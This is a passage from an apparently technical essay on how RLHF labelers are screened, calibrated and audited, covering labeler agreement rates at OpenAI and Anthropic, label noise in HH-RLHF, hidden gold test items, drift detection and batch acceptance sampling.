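Surprisingly, unscreened labelers agreed with one another more often than screened ones did, 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time compared with 72.6 ± 1.5%. After correction for guessing, the rates are 0.55 and 0.45. The gap would be hard to attribute to chance if the comparisons were independent. But one labeler's rankings of several responses to the same prompt are related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

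The two groups may have judged different kinds of comparisons. Most of the training comparisons were between responses from similar models, while the unscreened labelers judged finished models that differed greatly in quality. OpenAI doesn't say which comparisons it used for each agreement rate. Suppose both groups have an agreement rate of 95% on obvious comparisons and 65% on close ones. Their overall rate would be 72.5% if 25% of the comparisons were obvious, and 77.3% if 41% were. A moderate difference in the mix of comparisons could explain the whole gap, even if the groups were equally skilled.

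The responses labelers see also limit what they can disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that when language models generated four responses in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. If a religious labeler and a secular one see only secular words of comfort for a grieving user, they may well choose the same response. High agreement among either group of OpenAI's labelers could partly be due to a lack of variety in the responses.

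Changes to the instructions may also have lowered the screened labelers' agreement rate, if that figure includes work done under several versions. OpenAI revised the instructions throughout the project, and its priorities for the training data differed from those for the final evaluations. It had also tried to hire people who were sensitive to different groups' concerns, and such people might reasonably disagree more often. The unscreened labelers may also have relied on simple cues, such as length or a confident tone, which would have made them agree more often without making their judgments correct.

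Different comparisons seem the most likely explanation, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to check. Either way, the figures do not support the idea that screening made labelers agree with one another more.

### Splitting data by annotator

Researchers had tested models on new annotators before InstructGPT. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences. They trained a model on some annotators' examples, tested it on other annotators' examples, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy they got from a random split of the same size.

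On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 annotators, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points in all five tests that left out a group of less prolific annotators. Results were mixed on the other two datasets, with drops of up to about 10 points on one and 5 on the other. A random split would have hidden these drops because it puts examples by the same people in both the training and test data.

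A model might also do worse on a new annotator because that person's examples are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of a left-out annotator's examples into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. If the examples were just harder, training on some of them should have made little difference. On two of the datasets accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked information about that person's habits. Accuracy barely changed on the third, a much larger dataset with 380 annotators, where difficulty was the better explanation. OpenAI could have used the same check to find out how much of its 2.8-point drop came from differences in taste.

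These drops come from tests on text that the annotators wrote themselves, so they don't predict how much a reward model's performance would drop. A labeler who chooses between two existing responses leaves far fewer personal traces in the data. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) found a similar pattern in questions that people wrote about videos, where performance fell in nine of ten tests on an annotator left out of training.

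### Recent tests on new people

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran a closer equivalent of OpenAI's five-group experiment. They used Community Alignment, the preference dataset collected for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their method splits each person's reward into a part everyone shares and a part specific to that person. They fitted the shared part to 140 people, then tested it on 60 others.

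The shared part beat an existing reward model by 2.9 points on the new people and by 3.0 points on people it had trained on. Adding the personal parts didn't help, even for people who had made at least 200 comparisons. Adapting to a new person from only five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The method could detect personal taste that Eldagla and colleagues planted in artificial data, but they accept that it might miss weaker or more complicated differences.

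Other tasks leave more room for individual taste. *TIGER* (2026) describes reward models that learn what particular researchers, human or AI, look for in research ideas. A reward model trained on ratings from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted Haiku's preferences about nine points better than one trained on another language model's ratings. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, the best general-purpose model scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area. A small drop on new labelers in one project is therefore weak evidence that the drop will be small in another project with different prompts.

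The number of labelers matters as well as the number of labels. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, distinguish between predicting new choices by known raters and predicting choices by new raters. They derived a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can be from its error across the whole population of raters. With many raters, the limit depends mainly on the square root of

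(W / n + B) / m

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. W measures how much the model's error varies between comparisons by the same rater, and B measures how much its average error varies between raters. More comparisons per rater shrink W / n but leave B untouched. Suppose a reward model's accuracy varies between labelers with a standard deviation of five points. With 40 labelers, average accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.8 points, even if each of them makes a million comparisons. Halving it would take 160 labelers.

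The calculation also assumes that the labelers are a random sample of the people the developer cares about. If the developer has screened the labelers, hiring more of them improves its estimate of how people who pass the test would judge responses, but may not improve its estimate for everyone else.

### When everyone shares the bias

A reward model can predict new labelers' choices very well because the new labelers make the same mistakes as the old ones. Suppose labelers see 100 pairs, each with one direct response and one that hedges by stressing uncertainty. The direct response is better in 60 pairs, and the hedged one in 40. Every labeler, old or new, chooses the hedged response 90% of the time, whichever is better. The reward model learns to prefer the hedged response every time, so it matches a new labeler's choice in about 90 pairs but picks the better response in only 40.

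| | Direct response better (60 pairs) | Hedged response better (40 pairs) | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labeler chooses the better response | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Reward model chooses the better response | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Reward model predicts the labeler's choice | 54 | 36 | 90 |

The reward model predicts 90% of a new labeler's choices but picks the better response less than half the time. If labelers depart from its predictions independently, two of them agree 82% of the time, more often than labelers in either of OpenAI's groups did. Splitting the labelers into five groups would not reveal the problem, because every group has the same weakness.

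OpenAI suspected a milder problem with InstructGPT. It had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning acknowledging uncertainty, and thought this may have led them to reward hedging. When a user asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's response began by explaining that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. New labelers given the same instruction might have rewarded the same evasive answer, and so might researchers who believed in the instruction. To catch the problem, someone would have to check whether the question had a clear answer.

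### An experiment that could test calibration

To find out whether calibration improves labels, a developer could hire one pool of people and randomly split them into two groups. The calibrated group would practice with feedback based on researcher labels. The other group would get the same written instructions but never see the researchers' answers. It would practice for just as long, so that extra practice couldn't explain any difference between the groups. To test a screening exam, the developer would instead decide at random, for each batch of applicants, whether to hire using the exam or to hire at random.

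Both groups would then label the same pairs of responses, and the developer would train a reward model on each group's labels. Testing each model only on its own group's labels would not be enough, because a group that follows a simple rule is easy to predict. A model's score can also depend on which labels it is tested on. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of a task in which they marked tweets as hateful or offensive. Every layout covered the same tweets, but the share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%. The researchers trained models on each layout's labels and tested them on the labels from all five. The models did no better on labels from their own layout, but some layouts' labels were harder for every model to predict.

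So the developer should test both reward models on the same labels from a third group, whose members the researchers have neither selected nor trained. It should also use an outside criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's preference, such as whether the code runs, whether the factual claims are true, or whether users complete their task. The results might look like this:

| Calibrated model predicts the third group | Calibrated model on the outside criterion | Most likely explanation |
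|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Calibration improved the labels |
| Better | No better | Calibrated labels are closer to common taste, but no more valid on this criterion |
| No better | Better | Calibration taught labelers to notice things that most people miss |
| No better | No better | Any increase in agreement with researchers probably reflects their taste |

A reward model that does better on the outside criterion could easily do worse at predicting the third group's preferences, because a labeler who has learned to check facts may prefer a dull, accurate response that most people would reject. For matters of taste, there may be no outside criterion, and the developer would have to decide whose preferences count.

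Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, show that an outside check is possible even for values. They used surveys from 20 countries to generate artificial preference data, and trained separate language models for five of those countries. They compared the models' answers with scores from a separate study, which used a different theory of culture and surveyed a different population of more than 17,000 managers. Training brought the models closer to their countries' scores. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the trained models' answers more typical of their countries' values, although they saw only the prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most. Agarwal and colleagues did not study calibration, but a calibration experiment could use the same kind of check.

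The new labelers should also judge new kinds of prompts, because calibration might help only with the kind of text labelers practiced on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) checks for a similar limit in reward models by training them on one source of preference data and testing them both on unseen examples from that source and on other sources.

A two-point difference in accuracy between the reward models would be hard to detect in a small experiment. If their predictions differ on 20% of test comparisons, the accuracy difference has a standard error of about one point with 2,000 independent comparisons. That standard error doesn't account for differences between the labelers assigned by chance to each group. The developer could divide each group into several teams and train a reward model on each team's labels to see whether the effect of calibration is larger than the variation between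 teams.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a design close to this one in a simple driving game. They randomly assigned people to a control condition, to training in comparing routes by the total points a vehicle had collected, or to training in comparing them by how close the vehicle's decisions came to the best available. The ten people in each condition compared 50 pairs of routes. Because the researchers had set the game's rewards, they could check the reward functions learned from these comparisons against the true one.

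Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the standard they had learned more closely. But only training in judging decisions produced a reward function that led to better driving than the control condition, when the learning algorithm assumed the same standard. Training people to add up points led to comparatively poor results. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the training and then tested people on a different game, only those taught to add up points still followed their standard more closely than the control group. The researchers suspected that judging decisions in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

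A full test of calibration would also require training a language model against each reward model and having people examine the results. In OpenAI's 2019 summarization experiments, copying was rare in the original model's output and became the main strategy only after training. Two reward models could therefore score almost the same on ordinary comparisons but produce language models that behave very differently.

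## Anthropic's 2022 assistant data: choosing labelers by how they write

Anthropic spot-checked the writing of the people who trained its early assistant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses better. Anthropic set no cutoff for agreement with its researchers, whereas OpenAI gave InstructGPT applicants a soft cutoff of 75%. When Anthropic's researchers later compared labels, they and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

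The labelers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, and the dataset lists the other one as preferred. They judged replies to their own messages, whereas OpenAI's summarization labelers read strangers' posts.

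### The workers and what they were told

Bai and colleagues first invited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They then assessed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They put those who did well on a list of "select" workers and banned a small number whose data was very poor. The researchers also hired people through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

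The select group grew to about 30 workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, and regularly received the most important tasks. The Mechanical Turk half produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Mechanical Turk paid per task, which encouraged quick conversations, while Upwork paid by the hour. A second, larger group of Mechanical Turk workers did mostly red-teaming, on a less regular schedule.

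The researchers talked to the select workers daily on Slack to give guidance and discuss difficult cases. They largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but gave some direction on helpfulness. The longer instructions included sample responses with the researchers' comments. In one sample, the model quoted a flight price of $317, which it could not have known, and the researchers commented that workers should never reward this. In another, the model recommended feeding a new dog right next to the family cat, and the researchers noted that the advice was wrong and its statistics were invented. Most of the comments concerned honesty and accuracy, so workers probably learned more from them about what to check than about the researchers' taste.

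The 63% figure seems to come from a set of about 320 comparisons, which would give it a standard error of nearly three points. The researchers suspected that this sample was poor, because their reward model (they call it a preference model) was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They report agreement only for the workers as a group, so readers can't tell whether the best writers agreed with the researchers most often, which would have tested the conjecture directly. The sample was also too small for that test, since dividing it equally among 20 workers would give each of them 16 comparisons and a standard error of 12 points.

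### Why agreement was hard to score

Anthropic's researchers found that the usual method of checking labelers against gold labels didn't suit open-ended conversations. They tried having workers review one another's conversations and rate the choices made in them. Workers who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the responses were harder to tell apart. The models also changed frequently, so the comparisons did too.

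Suppose reviewers agree with any competent author on 75% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones. An author whose comparisons are 80% easy will score 72%, while an equally good author whose comparisons are 80% hard will score 63%. Screening by agreement would favor people who asked simple questions, and the dataset would lose some of its most useful conversations. A fixed set of test conversations would have avoided this problem, but workers would have been judging replies to someone else's messages.

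Spot-checks of writing avoided these difficulties but still compared labelers with the researchers' judgment, since someone at Anthropic had to decide which conversations were sophisticated. This standard may have favored labelers who shared the researchers' interests, even if it gave little indication of which responses those labelers preferred.

Good writing also mattered directly, because the workers supplied the prompts as well as the labels. Choosing people who asked varied and thoughtful questions could have improved the data even if writing skill had nothing to do with judgment. This argument would be much weaker for a project whose prompts come from customers.

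One experiment by Bai and colleagues supports the more general idea that the mix of data matters. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from their first model, and another on the same number drawn equally from three generations of models. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant. But the later models also wrote better responses, so variety may not have been the reason. The experiment also didn't test variety in what the workers wrote.

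Shen and colleagues also found that a dataset's size was a poor predictor of its value. In one comparison, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, another public dataset, outperformed one trained on 140,000 of Anthropic's. But Anthropic's data did best on reasoning tasks, regardless of sample size.

### Does good writing predict good judgment?

Anthropic's own evidence for the conjecture is discouraging. The researchers considered using workers' performance as reviewers to estimate how well they wrote conversations, but found "poor agreement" between the reviewing scores and their own spot-checks.

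This doesn't refute the conjecture, because both measures were probably noisy. Random error weakens the correlation between two measures according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If writing skill and judgment had a true correlation of 0.8, but each measure had a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.32. The researchers don't report a correlation or the reliability of either measure. They had good reason to distrust the reviewing scores, but the available data don't support their conjecture.

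A later project found a closer match between writing and judgment. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) needed people to judge debates between language models about short stories the judges had not read. They gave 30 recruits a week of practice on 24 questions, showing the correct answer after each one. In a second week, the recruits answered 24 harder questions without seeing the answers and explained every decision in writing.

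The researchers wanted a selection method that would work without an answer key. They measured how often each of the 30 recruits agreed with the group's consensus, and rated the writing quality of each recruit's explanations as high, medium or low. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone with a low writing score, which left 21 people. The two measures ranked recruits similarly. The bottom quarter for agreement was seven or eight of the nine people removed, so the writing score must have removed only one or two people whom the agreement score would have kept.

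Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to score the recruits and found that accuracy ranked them much as agreement with the consensus had. Some similarity between the rankings would be automatic if the consensus was usually right. If it was right on 22 of the 24 questions, for example, each recruit's agreement and accuracy scores could differ by at most two questions. Agreement would have been a worse guide to accuracy if a persuasive but false argument had fooled most of the group.

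This study supports reading people's explanations more than it supports Anthropic's method. An explanation shows how someone reached a decision, while an inventive question to a chatbot shows curiosity and fluency. Someone with plenty of both could easily still trust a confident answer too much. The sample was also small, and Khan and colleagues don't say how strongly the rankings were correlated.

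### How much a crowd can cancel out

Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. There is some evidence that many untrained judgments can approximate expert ones. *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings* (2025) found similarities between experts' ratings of essays and non-experts' choices between pairs of essays.

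Anthropic's crowd was small, however. If 20 people each supplied 4% of the labels and a great many others supplied the rest, personal quirks would affect the pooled labels a little under a fifth as much as they affect one person's. This estimate assumes that quirks are independent, but the select workers discussed difficult cases with one another and with the researchers. They also chose their own topics, so an odd preference about medical advice would cancel out only if other people asked for medical advice too.

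Mistakes that annotators share don't cancel out. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though the longer instructions warned them to be suspicious of links. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random, the average would have stayed about the same.

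When several people judge the same items, researchers can also estimate each person's bias and correct for it. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) did this in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* with 63,199 grades that students in an online course gave one another, and the correction made the grades significantly more accurate. Anthropic's workers mostly labeled only their own conversations, which made such correction much harder.

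A reward model can average over labelers even when each comparison has only one label. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as expected if training removed some of the workers' random error. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, the figure estimated earlier for OpenAI's summarization team, then 63% agreement between workers and researchers implies that the workers were right about 69% of the time. A reward model that removed all the workers' errors would then have agreed with a researcher on 84% of comparisons, far more than Anthropic's model did. Either the model was far from perfect, the workers shared many of their errors, or the researchers were less consistent than this assumes. If the researchers were right only 76% of the time, the workers were just as accurate.

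### What the reward models learned

The reward models did well on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic's researchers had built earlier. The largest scored 86%, while people in another team's study averaged 75%. So although the labelers often disagreed with the researchers on individual comparisons, a model trained on their choices usually matched the researchers' judgments on this test. The test pairs may have been much clearer than the ones the labelers saw, since the researchers had constructed them to illustrate good and bad behavior.

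The reward model's three most confident errors on the test were all failures of honesty. In one, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The better response admitted ignorance, and the worse one gave a fluent explanation that put the number of electors at 270. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. The model strongly preferred the fluent explanation. The researchers had told their workers that lying isn't helpful but hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, which fits this result. The researchers suggest another explanation, that these human-written responses were unlike anything in the training data.

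The final reward model predicted workers' choices with 74% accuracy on responses from the first model, 70% on the next generation and 67% on the last. Better responses were harder to tell apart. Workers also preferred the finished assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the assistant had been trained on preferences from largely the same pool of workers. Bai and colleagues advised caution about this result and noted that they had managed without sophisticated quality controls.

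### Comparing 63% with 77%

OpenAI's 2020 summarization labelers, who had practiced with researcher feedback, matched researchers 77% of the time, 14 points above the rate for Anthropic's labelers. The two projects differed in too many other ways to show that this practice caused the gap.

Researchers can check a summary against a post of limited length, but Anthropic's conversations could be about anything. Anthropic's workers also knew what they had meant by their questions, which the researchers had to guess. When a worker and a researcher disagreed, the worker may sometimes have been better informed.

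The accuracy of preference labels depends as much on the responses being compared as on the annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows this with a simple model in which the share of correct labels depends on the product β²σ². Here β is the annotator's ability to detect differences in quality, and σ² is how much quality varies between responses to the same prompt. About 73% of labels are correct when the product is 2, 78% when it is 4, and 84% when it is 10. Doubling σ² therefore improves the labels exactly as much as doubling β².

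*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because two groups judged the same 209 pairs. One group was highly educated in-house annotators who had had several rounds of training, and the other was members of the general public. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, only one group saw a tie. Training evidently didn't reverse many preferences on this material, but the test had no independent standard to show which group was right when they differed.

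### Label noise in the public dataset

Anthropic released the comparisons as a dataset now usually called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". By late 2024, developers had used it to train more than 200 models, and several teams had examined its labels.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three experienced members of their lab relabel 160 comparisons. By majority vote, the lab members preferred the response the original workers had rejected in 25% of cases and thought both responses were bad in another 25%. They called both responses good in some of the rest, so they preferred the workers' choice in at most half of all cases. When they preferred one response, they therefore agreed with the workers at most 67% of the time, close to what Anthropic's own researchers had found.

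Some of these contradictions are debatable. In the paper's example of a clear mistake, a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The worker chose a response about board games over one suggesting dancing, hiking and cooking. Yeh and colleagues take "others" to mean other activities, but the user could have meant other board games. Although the chosen response was weak because it didn't name any, the worker had probably written the question and knew which meaning was intended.

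*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that ten reward models trained on the dataset, taken together, preferred the rejected response in about 25% of the comparisons. This is weaker evidence of bad labels than it sounds, because it only means that the models' combined accuracy on their training data was about 75%. A check against GPT-4 is more informative. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly contradicted it, 96% of the 500 where they most strongly supported it, and 54% of the pairs where the two responses scored about equally. In one pair from this last group, a user asked for help planning an outdoor running routine, and it is hard to see which response should be preferred. One asked what kind of running the user liked, and the other asked what kind of program they wanted.

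*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions and found that language models trained on the altered data did better overall. This suggests that most of the reversed labels had been wrong, though some must have been correct.

People are also inconsistent in their own judgments of this material. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave graduate students 720 comparisons from HH-RLHF and also had them score each response separately. With ties counted as a separate answer, the preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% agreement between different students. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from inconsistency in each person's own judgment.

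Annotators also disagree in datasets whose workers were not chosen for their writing. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two later datasets with several annotators per comparison and found substantial disagreement about which response was better in 39% of comparisons in one and 24% in the other. Shen and colleagues suspected that HH-RLHF's labels were relatively noisy, because when they reversed labels, reward models trained on it became uncertain sooner than models trained on two of the three other datasets they studied. But they also found that HH-RLHF contained many pairs of similar responses, which could produce the same uncertainty even with careful labelers.

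The largest problem in the red-teaming data was the quality of the responses workers had to choose between. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the responses the dataset labels harmless. Only 11.8% refused or explained the danger in an acceptable way. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Chehbouni and colleagues also criticize Anthropic for leaving "harmful" undefined, which led some workers to probe for violent crimes and others to ask about alphabet soup. A definition would have made the prompts more consistent, but workers would still have lacked a good response to compare with the bad one.

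Yeh and colleagues blame some of the noise on the lack of a "both are bad" option. The helpfulness task had a partial substitute, since its instructions told workers to express only a weak preference when both responses had serious problems, and Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of the dataset. The lab members' judgments on a quarter of their sample suggest that many bad pairs got through anyway, either because workers didn't use the weakest setting or because they thought one response was good.

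## Hidden test questions and drift checks

Screening shows how labelers judged before they started work, but their standards can change later. Anthropic found it difficult to check labelers after screening because each one labeled their own conversations. A developer that chooses which comparisons labelers see can mix in hidden test items and track each labeler's score from week to week.

The method comes from crowdsourcing sites, where employers rarely know the workers and many tasks have a definite answer. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes a version that the company CrowdFlower ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers labeled an online shop's search results as matching, not matching, off topic or spam. An iPhone case, for example, did not match a search for "iphone". Workers first had to get through 20 test items, with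 an explanation of each mistake. They then saw five more test items for every 20 ordinary results. CrowdFlower warned workers whose accuracy fell too low and blocked them if they didn't improve.

### Writing and retiring test items

Test items for preference data should use the same kinds of prompts and the same models as ordinary comparisons, and appear among them at random. Some should be hard. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that when crowdworkers drew boxes around objects in images, accuracy fell as items took more effort, which a test of only quick items would have missed.

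A developer can also generate test items automatically by taking a good response, adding a definite error such as a wrong date, and pairing the two versions. The gold labels are then almost certain to be right, and the developer can make thousands of items. But these items test only whether labelers notice the kinds of error the developer inserted, so a labeler could get all of them right and still be unable to judge whether a tactful refusal is better than a blunt one.

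Gold labels that depend on a researcher's judgment need checking too. Suppose a researcher is right 84% of the time, labelers are right 80% of the time, and all mistakes are independent. The odds that a gold label is wrong start at 0.16 / 0.84, or about 0.19. Each labeler who rejects the label multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and each one who accepts it divides them by 4. If six of ten labelers reject it, the odds that it is wrong rise to about three to one. Labelers may make the same mistake, so the researchers should reread the item before reversing the label, and leave the item out of everyone's score in the meantime.

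Telling labelers which test items they missed may improve their work. In the image experiment, visible test questions with regular feedback were the only standard quality-control method that helped. But this feedback also reveals the items, so a project that wants to both teach and measure should use separate items for each. It should retire a hidden item once a labeler has seen it, when a change in the instructions affects the answer, or when newer responses no longer resemble it, as happened to the test items in OpenAI's 2019 project.

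### Labelers learn the mix of answers

Le and colleagues randomly assigned workers to five versions of a task, in which "not matching" was the right answer to 8%, 23%, 47%, 56% or 84% of the test items. About 83% of the results used to measure accuracy were "not matching". Average accuracy rose steadily with the share of "not matching" test items, from 69% to 79%. Workers seem to have noticed which answer was usually right and leaned toward it. Even the most accurate group scored below the 83% or so that someone would have got by answering "not matching" every time.

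The pattern changed when the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote. Votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose test items were split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching". The group whose test items most resembled the real mix reached 85%. Workers who had learned to expect one answer may have missed the same exceptions, in which case voting could not correct their errors. The percentages suggest a test set of 600 results. The gap would then be only 16 results, which is fairly weak evidence for Le and colleagues' advice to use an even mix.

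Labelers can learn a bias from preference test items even when the developer shuffles the order of the responses. If the longer response is right in 16 of 20 items, a labeler can score 80% by always choosing it. If labelers also get feedback, careful ones may learn to favor length without meaning to. If the longer response were right in ten items and the shorter in the other ten, always choosing the longer one would score only 50%.

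An even mix makes the overall score a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary work, though. Suppose a labeler is right on 90% of comparisons where the longer response is better and 60% where the shorter one is. If the longer response is better in 80% of ordinary comparisons, the labeler would score 84% on those but only 75% on the balanced test. The developer should look at the two scores for longer and shorter responses separately, because the 30-point gap between them reveals the bias.

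### When workers recognize the test

Writing good test items is expensive, so projects tend to reuse a small set. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who cooperate can exploit this reuse to identify likely test items. Randomizing the items or generating them automatically does not fully solve the problem.

Rotating test items limits how much of the set labelers can share. If a project has 200 test items and gives each labeler a random 20 in a week, ten labelers who share their items will together have seen 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of the set after one week. With 2,000 items, they will have seen about 10%. A developer can also look for leaks by comparing scores on new and older items, provided that it decided at random which items to release first, since the older items might otherwise just be easier.

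Labels can still be good after test items leak. In an experiment with data from a real crowdsourcing platform, Checco and colleagues found that workers spent more time on the items flagged as likely tests but didn't neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose. Even so, the test scores would overstate the accuracy of the ordinary labels, so the developer would no longer know how accurate those labels were.

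Researchers can prevent labelers from recognizing test items by choosing which comparisons to check after the labeler has finished. The disadvantage is that researchers have to label new comparisons for every check.

### How small a change an audit can detect

Weekly scores, like short screening tests, are noisy because they use few items. For a labeler who matches the gold label 80% of the time, the standard error with n independent items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or about nine percentage points for 20 items and three for 160. The next table shows how often a developer would notice if the labeler's true rate fell to 70%.

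| Hidden items | Standard error | Score that triggers a review | Steady 80% labeler reviewed by mistake | Fall to 70% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 12 or fewer | 3% | 23% |
| 80 | 4.5 points | 57 or fewer | 4% | 64% |
| 160 | 3 points | 118 or fewer | 3% | 87% |

With 20 items a week, the developer will probably miss the fall in any given week. If it has 40 labelers, it will also review more than one a week, on average, for no reason. Using 160 items would work much better, but that is 40% of the work of someone who labels 400 comparisons a week. A low weekly score is therefore a reason to look at more of a labeler's comparisons, but weak grounds for firing them.

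Combining results over time makes better use of a small number of items. In one kind of running-total chart, the developer starts each labeler at zero, adds three points for a wrong answer and subtracts one for a right answer. The total tends to fall by 0.2 per item for a labeler who is right 80% of the time (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2) and to rise by 0.2 for one who is right 70% of the time. The developer never lets the total fall below zero, so that good weeks can't hide a later decline.

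Suppose a total of 24 triggers a review. A steady 80% labeler will reach it after about 1,060 items on average, or roughly once a year at 20 items a week. A labeler whose rate falls to 70% when the total is zero will reach it after about 89 items, or four to five weeks. Reviewing anyone who scores 12 or fewer in a single week would take about as long to catch the same fall, but would falsely flag the steady labeler about every 31 weeks. The chart is better, but both methods are slow. A labeler who makes 400 comparisons a week would complete nearly 1,800 after the fall before the chart gave a warning.

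### Finding out what changed

A labeler's score can fall because the labeler has drifted, the comparisons have become harder, the researchers have changed the instructions, or some new gold labels are wrong. To tell these causes apart, the developer has to compare labelers on the same items.

| Likely cause | Pattern in the scores |
|---|---|
| One labeler has drifted | That labeler's score falls while others' scores on the same items hold steady |
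| The items are harder | Most labelers do worse on new items but not on older ones of the same kind |
| The instructions have changed | Most scores fall on the same date, mainly on items the new rule affects |
| Some gold labels are wrong | Most of the misses are on a few items, where labelers agree with one another |
| The whole group has drifted | Most scores fall, even on items as difficult as the old ones |

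If one labeler's agreement with the researchers falls from 80% to 70% while everyone else's falls from 80% to 72% on the same items, only two points of the ten-point drop are specific to that labeler. Retraining that person would address only a small part of the problem.

Drift across the whole group is the hardest to detect, because there are no steady annotators to compare against. A developer can prepare by writing a large set of test items at the start, dividing it at random into monthly sets, and keeping each set secret until its month. Random division should make the sets about equally difficult, so a steady decline in scores is unlikely to come from the items. The fixed-baseline check from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project is an alternative that needs no gold labels.

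Before blaming the labelers, researchers should also relabel some old items, in case their own standard is the one that moved.

### Accepting or rejecting whole batches

Two related projects at Peking University checked preference data after labelers had finished it. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of judgments about how helpful and how harmless responses are. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used similar data to train language models. In both projects, a data-labeling company reviewed each batch first. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels in their sample. Any rejection had to involve at least two researchers.

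Both teams explain that complete agreement would have been unrealistic and too expensive for the company, and warn that demanding it could introduce more of the researchers' own biases. The 90% rule gives some protection against this. Labelers who match the researcher on nearly everything else can ignore a quirk that affects 5% of comparisons, but they can't expect to pass if they ignore one that affects 20%.

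The rule's accuracy depends on batch size because researchers check a fixed percentage of each batch. This table gives the chance that a batch is accepted when researchers check 20 or 100 labels, assuming the labels are independent.

| True agreement in the batch | 20 checked, 18 needed | 100 checked, 90 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 1% |
| 85% | 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 68% | 58% |
| 95% | 92% | 99% |

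A small sample lets through many batches below the standard. With either sample size, a batch at exactly 90% has a substantial chance of rejection, so a company that wants to be paid without repeating the work must aim well above 90%. This weakens the protection the teams wanted to give against their own biases.

#### When the criteria were the problem

About 70 of roughly 200 candidates qualified to label BeaverTails by matching at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a screening test. Yet the researchers rejected every batch they received in the first two weeks, and early agreement was only 60–70%. The test evidently did not measure how well people would do the actual job.

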